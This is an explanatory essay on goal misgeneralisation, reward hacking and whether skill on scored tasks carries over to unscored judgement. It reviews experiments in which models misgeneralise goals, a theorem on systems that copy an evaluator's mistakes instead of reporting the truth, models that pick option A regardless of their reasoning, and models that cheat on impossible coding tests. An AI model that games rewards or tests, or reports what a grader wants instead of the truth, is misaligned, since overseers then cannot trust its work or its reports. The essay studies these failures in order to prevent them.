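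Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with the same certainty. For its DeepSeekMath-V2 model, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a second model to grade such proofs and used the grades as rewards. This works only if the grader is good. When Petrov and colleagues tested models as graders in early 2025, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human experts gave them 0.9. o4-mini graded more accurately but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. Graders have presumably improved along with the models that write the proofs, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) is one of the newer studies of how far to trust them.

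## How the goal a system learns can differ from the goal specified

A model that can write sound proofs might use that ability to find out what is true, or only to satisfy whoever marks the proofs. Good marking rewards both goals equally, as with the learners that aimed for correct totals or for accepted ones. Training can therefore produce the capacity without determining which goal the model will use it for.

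*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a description of behaviour. A system has the goal of doing a task if, in a given setting, it does that task well without further training. It need not want anything or represent the goal internally, and its behaviour in one setting may fit several goals.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Shah and colleagues use three kinds of specification that Ortega and colleagues distinguished in 2018. The *ideal specification* ("wishes") is what the designers have in mind. The *design specification* ("blueprint") is what they write down and use to build the system. The *revealed specification* ("behaviour") is the goal that best describes what the system then does. Language models show how the first two can differ. Designers may want a model that responds sensibly to any prompt, but they write down a score for predicting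 the next word. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes this score as a powerful but far from perfect proxy.

*Specification gaming* happens when a system satisfies the literal specification of a goal without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Because stacking is difficult, the arm learned to turn the red block upside down instead, which raised its bottom face. To rule this out, the designers would also have needed to require that the red block stay the right way up and line up with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such omissions matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a good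 algorithm may find a loophole that a poor one would miss.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right in every training case, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward there. It then pursues that goal competently in new situations where the two goals conflict. Applying the original reward to the bad behaviour distinguishes the two failures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the upturned block earns a high reward, whereas a misgeneralising agent earns a low one.

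Whether a failure counts as a flaw in the specification depends on what the specification includes. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environments, so by their standard a set of environments that never separates two goals is a flaw in the specification. Shah and colleagues include only the scoring function. Under either definition, designers have to correct the reward if it is wrong, and add new situations if the environments don't separate the goals.

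### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else affects the score. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that went for the coin would have scored the same as one that went for the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

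An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training on 100,000 levels. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, so the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, someone might have thought that the agent had half learned the intended goal.

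Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the network also had a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the agent had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the goal the agent learned" is a simplification.

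When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, misgeneralisation became much less common, and placing it at random in more levels reduced it further. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with search tools, by contrast, an irrelevant cue still caused many needless searches even when a fifth of the relevant training questions lacked it. The difference may arise because a needless search seldom changed the answer, whereas an agent that misses the coin loses all the points for that level.

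Varied training helps only if it includes cases where the possible goals call for different actions. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places near the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Another agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in the training favoured either colour or shape, so whether that choice was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

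Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training has to be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, since an agent that had only memorised sequences of moves would get stuck. There also has to be another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on the learner's inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to favour goals that use simpler features or bring more frequent success. In one game, for example, agents earned points by opening chests with keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although they could use only half of them.

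They also propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, the probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 when it led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it broke down after a change in the starting point.

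Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They instructed it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for the unknown values and answering once it knew them all. They also gave it ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. The model coped with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right total only after the user replied. The examples fitted both the instruction and a rule of always asking at least one question, and the model followed the rule. No parameters changed, so goals can misgeneralise from a prompt as well as from training.

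### What a training history predicts

These experiments show that a learner can acquire the wrong goal, but they give little basis for predicting which one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question with 298 agents that learned to find objects in small mazes. Each goal object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue. They varied the goal's shape and colour, whether an agent had one or two stages of training, and whether the mazes contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, including some with colours and shapes that had never marked a goal.

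Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two such objects, yet the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

For agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

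Three things helped to predict what an agent would pursue. First, some features mattered more than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. This ranking does not hold for every learner and task, since the maze agent that preferred the yellow gem chose by colour. Second, goals from the first stage persisted after the second. Third, if both stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature less, than it otherwise would have.

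To explain these effects, Brown and Young propose a method called *latent policy gradients*. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a fixed level, and more noticeable features get a larger share of the increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level is 5 and shape gets four fifths of any increase. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts at 1 because it is red, so training has to add 4, of which "ring" gets 3.2 and "red" gets 0.8.

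The red ring is now worth 5, but the red cross is worth 5.8, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it has just learned. No crosses appear in the second stage, so nothing lowers their value. An agent trained only on the red ring would have valued "ring" at 4 instead of 3.2.

The full method also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. With one set of 57 fitted numbers for all the agents, it predicted their choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. It still made good predictions for agents with two stages of training when they fitted it only to agents with one. Ignoring the first stage made the predictions worse, but a version that ignored only the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order explained only a little of the variation. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze,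 with a single run for each training history. The researchers also knew in advance which features might matter, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Reporting the truth or the evaluator's verdict

A game program can always detect whether an agent has touched the coin. But when people judge the answers, they may be unable to score the cases that would distinguish two goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report honestly what it believes, even about *latent variables*, which are facts that the people giving feedback cannot observe directly.

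Let Y be the fact in question and D the system's answer. Friedl and colleagues define two standards:

- The answer D = y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y.
- The answer D = y is *honest* if, given what the system observes, its own model of the world makes no other value of Y more probable than y.

Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If he trusts them when they are wrong, his decision is honest but not truthful, because he lacks information. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes also makes an honest but untruthful decision, in his case because he has a false model of the world.

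Developers usually cannot see a system's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but in some circumstances they could reward truth instead. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system's observations determine the answer, and the system is capable enough, then its best guesses are always true, so the honest policies are the same as the truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have an accurate causal model of it.

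In practice, an answer earns a reward of 1 if D matches the evaluator's verdict, E, and 0 otherwise. This rewards true answers only when the evaluator is right. Friedl and colleagues call a system that always gives the evaluator's verdict an *evaluation simulator*.

Their main example is a system that labels code "correct" or "incorrect", with an engineer checking the labels. It might learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say.

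| Code | Engineer's verdict | "Say whether the code is correct" | "Say what the engineer would say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle bug | correct | incorrect | correct |

If the training set consists of 10,000 pieces of code that are either sound or obviously faulty, both policies earn 10,000 points. They behave differently only when the code contains a bug that would fool the engineer.

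Adding subtle bugs to the training set favours the evaluation simulator if the engineer still does the marking. With 100 such bugs, the simulator earns all 10,100 points and the honest system only 10,000. This illustrates *Theorem 5.1*: if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal by the training reward is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is *learnable* if the system's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer misses a certain kind of bug 90 per cent of the time, calling such code "correct" earns 0.9 points on average and the honest answer earns 0.1. If the engineer misses it 30 per cent of the time, the honest answer earns 0.7 and is still the better policy, so occasional random slips do no harm.

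The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training, and it uses two more definitions. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. A goal Ũ *substantially diverges* from the training goal U if, in at least one distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U.

*Lemma 1* applies to training that may produce any agent that is optimal for the goal U throughout the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, that training may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere. Its policies in training are optimal for Ũ and, because of the ambiguity, also for U, so training may produce this agent. In the distribution where the goals diverge, it still pursues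 Ũ and does very badly by U.

*Theorem 5.2* applies the lemma to truth and verdicts. If the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes in some other distribution, training that is indifferent between all capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The engineer therefore faces a dilemma, because a system trained on labels for the hard cases would learn to copy the engineer's mistakes, but without those cases the reward cannot favour the honest system.

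Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that expose the error are rare. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese, the maximum reward in a level is 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one level in a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent.

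Their solution is to train the agent on levels that an adversary picks to maximise the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible score). The agent can see the whole level, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy with regret of at most 0.01 in every level also has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, even one where the cheese is never in the corner. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though the methods did not always find a policy with regret that low.

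This guarantee assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels the adversary picks. If the engineer supplied the scores, the adversary would look for code on which the system disagreed with the engineer, and training would remove the disagreement even when the system was right.

### Whether real training is indifferent

Lemma 1 follows almost directly from its definitions, so how much Theorem 5.2 matters in practice depends on whether real training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either. Because this condition depends partly on what developers know, the theorem would still apply to a learner that strongly favoured honesty until somebody could show that it did. In their abstract, they state without mentioning indifference that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain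 to produce an honest agent. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, because training may produce one agent much more easily than another even if both behave identically during it.

Real learners have such preferences. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong goals when they repeated the training from different random starting points. If agents had been equally likely to learn to seek the coin or the end of the level, some of them should have gone for the coin.

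Models given the same training can also learn different things from it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right every time, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. On new questions with the options shuffled, the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and it chose A 94 per cent of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family still solved the problems after the same training. Some models from other families responded differently from Qwen models of similar size, so size was not the only factor.

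Some models that chose A could still do the maths. In one example, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but answered A. Another language model classified 66 per cent of this model's responses as having reasoning that supported the right answer but a wrong choice. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number in the reasoning, gave 19 per cent. Choosing A takes no skill, so this is a weaker example of competently pursuing a goal than the coin agent. But the habit spread beyond maths. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, a smaller Qwen model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B.

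It is harder to guess whether a learner would tend toward honesty or toward simulating the evaluator. It might simulate the evaluator because checking code as an engineer does may be easier than checking it thoroughly, and because language models begin by learning to predict what people write. But predicting an engineer's mistakes requires knowledge of the engineer as well as the code, and perfect training labels contain no mistakes to learn from, so the learner might tend toward honesty instead.

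The theorem also gives no probabilities. It would hold whether training produced an evaluation simulator once in a million runs or every time. The experiments do not provide these probabilities either, because researchers designed many of them to produce misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own examples.

The theorems also assume that agents are optimal in training. Relaxing this assumption can help or hurt developers. A learner that is very good but not optimal may never pick up an engineer's rare mistakes, so it could stay honest where, by Theorem 5.1, an optimal one would not. But if slightly suboptimal agents can pass training, so can agents whose goals conflict with the intended one in a few training cases, such as the mouse that always goes to the corner.

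### Why training constrains capacities more than goals

In CoinRun, the agent's skills carried over to new levels but the intended goal did not. Rewards help explain why. Suppose a level has ten jumps and missing any of them ends the attempt. An agent that misjudges one jump in fifty will finish only 82 per cent of levels, so it loses 18 per cent of the available reward, and training will improve its jumping. An agent heading for the wall instead of the coin loses no reward, so training does not correct this.

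The same skill also serves many goals. An agent needs to know how far it can jump whether it is heading for the coin or the wall, so its reward improves its jumping either way. The theorems that capable agents contain world models reflect this difference, since they take the agent's goal as given. The misgeneralising agent in the proof of Lemma 1 has a world model that is correct "up to the utility function".

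Further experience is also more likely to correct a false belief than a wrong goal. An agent that is wrong about how far it can jump will fall short, and it may be able to learn from this. But if it is wrong only about what its designers wanted, all its predictions can still be correct. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties, and scored worse than an agent moving at random. Following a partner had always earned rewards in training, so the agent had little need to learn from penalties and may never have done so.

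This difference between capacities and goals is one of degree. Training also leaves a capacity unsettled if mistakes in using it barely lower the training score, as with carries that cross many columns. And it can settle a goal if pursuing the wrong one lowers the score enough, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of levels. In the code example, the engineer's labels on easy cases never reward a system for finding subtle bugs, so they do not guarantee that it can find them. It would have to learn to do so from other training, such as writing programs that must pass tests, or by extending what it learned from the obvious bugs.

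## Whether skill at scored tasks carries over to tasks nobody can score

If a system could find subtle bugs because it had learned to write working programs, it would be applying a skill learned on work that a computer can check to work that the engineer cannot. Developers hope for the same kind of transfer on a much larger scale. They train language models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and on advice, which graders mark against written criteria. But they also want models to have good judgement in research, philosophy and ethics, where nobody has a reliable score. A scientist who chooses between two lines of research may wait years to find out whether the choice was good, and usually never learns what the other line would have produced. Philosophers can disagree for centuries about whether an argument works.

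If skill at scored tasks carries over to tasks nobody can score, ordinary training will improve models' judgement too. If it doesn't, models will keep getting better at checkable work while their judgement lags behind, and people may not notice because they have no score for judgement.

### Two expectations

The hopeful view is that much of what a model learns from mathematics is useful anywhere, such as checking a step or noticing that two claims can't both be true. In an online discussion, Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimated how much more practice a model would need if it trained on a nearby task instead of the task itself. His best guess was 3 to 10 times as much for a model that practises olympiad problems and then has to judge which of two proofs is clearer. So if 1,000 graded comparisons of proofs would bring a model up to some standard, 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems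 would too. Pfau added that the ratio would vary, because practice on one narrow thing has diminishing returns. He also accepted that some areas need training of their own, plausibly including some that nobody can verify.

In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the opposite worry, arguing that machine learning would widen the gap between how well people achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. One of his examples was the difference between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. If developers reward a model for philosophical essays that graders like, it will learn to write what they like, just as a model trained on the approval of hurried judges learned to convince them without becoming more accurate.

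Pfau's estimate and Christiano's warning could both be right, because the estimate is about tasks that the model never practises, while the warning is about tasks that developers score anyway, using an unreliable evaluator. A developer who took the warning seriously could leave hard-to-check tasks out of training, but would then depend entirely on skill carrying over from the tasks that were scored.

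### From mathematics to medicine and law

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested how far the gains from rewarding checkable answers spread. They took 18 models whose training data was published and compared each with its version before reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which included questions in medicine, law and finance.

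On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, but results varied widely. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own area and lost 23 outside it, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points in both. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training areas, but eight also got worse inside them, so some of the training was poor.

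Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive questions. Training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other. Models trained only on code improved more at mathematics (15.44 points) than at code (9.49).

These models differed in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same method and 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from many other subjects. All three got worse at the knowledge-intensive questions. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code, and the copy trained on many other subjects improved at mathematics.

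Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code share a structure, and that looser kinds of reasoning include this structure along with much else. This would explain why the third copy improved at mathematics, but not why it got worse at the kind of reasoning it had practised. Some skill did carry over when the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, which gained 6.47 points on mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.41 points elsewhere.

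Some of the scores probably measure something other than reasoning. A model trained on finance fell from 3.26 to 1.28 per cent on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent. Presumably the model, both before and after the training, wasn't giving its answers in a format the marking program could read. A medical question may also depend on a fact that a model can't learn from algebra, so a score in medicine that doesn't improve isn't proof that the model's reasoning failed to carry over.

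The study's biggest limitation here is that all 16 benchmarks can be scored, so it measured only how well skill carries over from one kind of checkable task to another. It still gives some reason to doubt that skill at mathematics carries over to ethics and philosophy, which seem at least as different from mathematics as a medical exam is. But the largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and most had trained on only one or two subjects. Developers train their best models on a far wider range of tasks, which may encourage more general habits.

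### Learning from poor rewards

Developers who want to train on hard-to-check tasks will have few reliable labels or have to use rewards that are often wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, imitated these conditions on tasks with known answers so they could measure what the models had learned. They cut the training set to as few as eight problems, corrupted some of the answer keys, or replaced the keys with rewards computed from the model's own outputs. One such reward, used in earlier work, is given when an answer matches the model's most common answer.

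With eight mathematics problems, repeated over and over, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Steps before training reward levelled off | Gain on mathematics test | Gain on science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

The Llama model earned full reward soonest and learned the least that carried over to other tasks. Rahman and colleagues found more generally that models that reached the maximum reward quickly had mostly memorised the answers, whereas models that generalised had a long period in which training reward and test scores rose together.

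They then found a property that predicted, before reinforcement learning began, which models would generalise. It was *reasoning faithfulness*, the extent to which a model's written steps logically support its final answer. This fits the finding, described earlier, that a reward for answers can't keep reasoning sound if the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. Variety in a model's outputs did not predict generalisation, even though a model that tries many approaches has more chances to find a good one. The Llama models' outputs were more varied than the Qwen models' throughout training, but the Llama models generalised poorly.

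Training can also teach faithfulness. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama base model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it then generalised in all three poor conditions. Training it on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. Extra training on mathematical text helped further but could not replace the worked reasoning.

A gain of 30 points from training on eight problems can hardly come from learning new mathematics. The models must have been learning to use the mathematics they already had, which may be why extra training on mathematical text helped so much. On graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text, even a Qwen model did worse once half or more of the answer keys were wrong. Philosophy and ethics are common in training text, so by this reasoning models may have plenty to draw on. But that text contains bad arguments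 as well as good ones, so somebody still has to reward the good ones.

Wrong answer keys are also a milder problem than a grader with a consistent bias, because a model can learn to exploit the bias. A model can similarly exploit rewards based on its own outputs. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which prolonged training on such rewards led to reward hacking and a collapse in performance.

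### Whether good conduct carries over

Much of what people want from a model in ethics is good conduct, such as admitting a mistake or refusing to invent evidence. Most language models already know how to do these things, so training may only need to make them more consistent. That consistency could carry over from one area to another more easily than a skill the model lacks.

Bad conduct learned in one task can spread to others. Researchers found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether good conduct spreads too. The team wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.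 They had a language model turn these into realistic conversations in twelve areas of life, each with its own marking criteria. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward a clear retraction and a summary that contains only checkable claims.

These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same computing power. The researchers gave both models 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

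For a harder test, they trained another model with extra conversations only about health and gave it 19 evaluations on other subjects. It did better on 17 of them, with an average gain of 11.3 points over the 19. Some of the results were:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Comparison model | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
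| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The coding result is the hardest to explain by tone alone. When a language model marks the answers, a trained model might gain points just by sounding careful and modest. But no honest program can pass the tests in an impossible coding task, so a model that passes them must have cheated. The health-trained model cheated much less, although its score of 0.4 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

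To check whether the conversations rather than the reward had caused the change, Jagadeesh and colleagues also used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. So the change that spread was one the reward had specifically encouraged.

The trained model's good behavior was also harder to undo. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. After further training on harmful medical advice, the trained model again kept more of its good behavior. But the comparison model in that experiment had no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

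It is less clear whether the training strengthened one broad tendency or many separate ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI's models on many alignment evaluations and found that a model's rank on one was only weakly related to its rank on another (the average correlation was about 0.11). But the correlations were stronger than chance would produce, which suggests some common cause. The method also depends on people choosing the right traits and writing sensible criteria for them. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that which values AI systems should have is a wider question for society.

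### Documents and reasons

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), by another OpenAI team, describes an attempt to shape a model's conduct through the documents it was trained on. The team trained one model on 230,000 invented documents, including news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. They trained a second model on the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

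On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. The effect disappeared in settings less like the documents. In conversation, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs behaved about equally well on most evaluations, and on one benchmark the second did better. Both generally did at least as well as the model that had read neither kind of document, so the subject of the documents may have mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. When the models acted as agents, using tools over many steps, the three did not differ significantly overall.

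The two OpenAI studies used different models, data and training procedures, so their results are not enough to conclude that training with rewards changes conduct but training on documents doesn't. OpenAI points out that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. The documents also described what fictional AIs did, and accounts of a model's own rules, or worked examples of applying them, might have had more effect.

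Anthropic puts more weight on explanation. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives reasons for the conduct it sets out. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands those reasons will behave well in situations that no rule anticipated. On Hills's account of understanding, the ability to apply reasons to new situations is the right one to aim for, but a model can memorise reasons without understanding them, as a pupil can memorise the explanation of carrying.

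Researchers at Google DeepMind make a related distinction between *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. In one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' examples, a student with a report due has lost the data from a laboratory experiment, and the trained model tells the student not to invent numbers. It might say this because invented data would mislead the teacher, or because refusing to make up data tends to score well. Testers could find out which by changing the case. If the teacher had asked for made-up numbers to practise drawing graphs, a competent model would supply them, while a model that had only learned to refuse might not. This is the same method as pairing a robot's instruction with the wrong coloured cup, and it requires someone who can say which details ought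 to change the answer. Almost anyone can do that for easy cases, but testers may disagree about which details matter on a disputed question, such as how to weigh the interests of future people.

### Judgement tasks in late 2026

The best current evidence on judgement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

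METR also set tasks whose results only people could judge. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are nevertheless improving at these tasks. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Judgement seems to be improving along with checkable skills, though from a lower level, as we would expect if skill only partly carries over, as Pfau suggested. But the models of 2026 also had more training of every kind, probably including feedback on open-ended work, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on mathematics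 and code. There are also too few tasks to establish a trend. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Other measurements suggest a gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has recently sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the two companies' figures as about 16 and 9 minutes respectively.

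Those ratios don't isolate the effect of a task being hard to score. Work inside a company also involves vague requests, unfamiliar code and things that only colleagues know, and any of these could make a model fail even if the result were easy to check. To measure that effect, researchers would need pairs of tasks that differ only in how hard they are to score.

### Judging work without an answer key

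Showing that skill has carried over to an unscored task requires some way to tell good work from bad on that task. Estimating Pfau's ratio, for example, means finding out whether olympiad practice takes 3 times or 10 times as long as direct practice to make a model good at judging clarity, so someone has to measure how well the model judges clarity. If they could do that easily and reliably, developers could train on the measurement and would have much less need for carry-over.

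A measurement that is too slow or expensive for training can still be good enough for an occasional test. Forecasts and proposed experiments, for example, can be checked once their outcomes are known. But by the usual statistical standards (95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power), it takes nearly 200 outcomes to distinguish an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time from a coin toss. If each outcome takes two years, developers will have replaced the model long before they have an answer. The observed outcomes are also a biased sample, because people rarely carry out the proposals they reject.

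Panels of experts are quicker. METR's staff served as a panel when they marked the models' evaluation designs, and OpenAI used criteria written by doctors for some of its health evaluations. A panel is good at removing careless mistakes. If five experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But a panel is no better than a single expert if all its members fall for the same kind of bad argument. In medicine, panels can check their shared assumptions against what happens to patients. Moral philosophers have no equivalent check, and if a model disagreed with all of them, its answer might be a mistake or might contain something they had missed.

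Researchers can also test whether skill carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. They train a model only on problems that a weak evaluator could mark, then test it on harder problems whose answers they have but kept out of training. For example, they could train a model to find obvious bugs in code, then test it on subtle bugs that other people had already found. If the model reports the subtle bugs without having been rewarded for doing so, its skill has carried over at least that far. They could also reward a model for short proofs and test it on long ones. The test imitates the real situation fairly well because the model gets no feedback on the hard cases.

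Tests of whether a skill carries over to harder problems can only use problems that somebody has solved. Bugs that engineers eventually found may differ from bugs that no engineer would ever find, and a model trained partly on human writing may miss the same things as the people who wrote it. Still, the more levels of difficulty a skill has carried over to, the more reasonable it is to expect it to carry over to the next. Mathematics and code have many such levels. In ethics, it is hard even to say which questions are easy, beyond a set on which nearly everyone agrees, and people who agree on those can still hold many different views about the rest.
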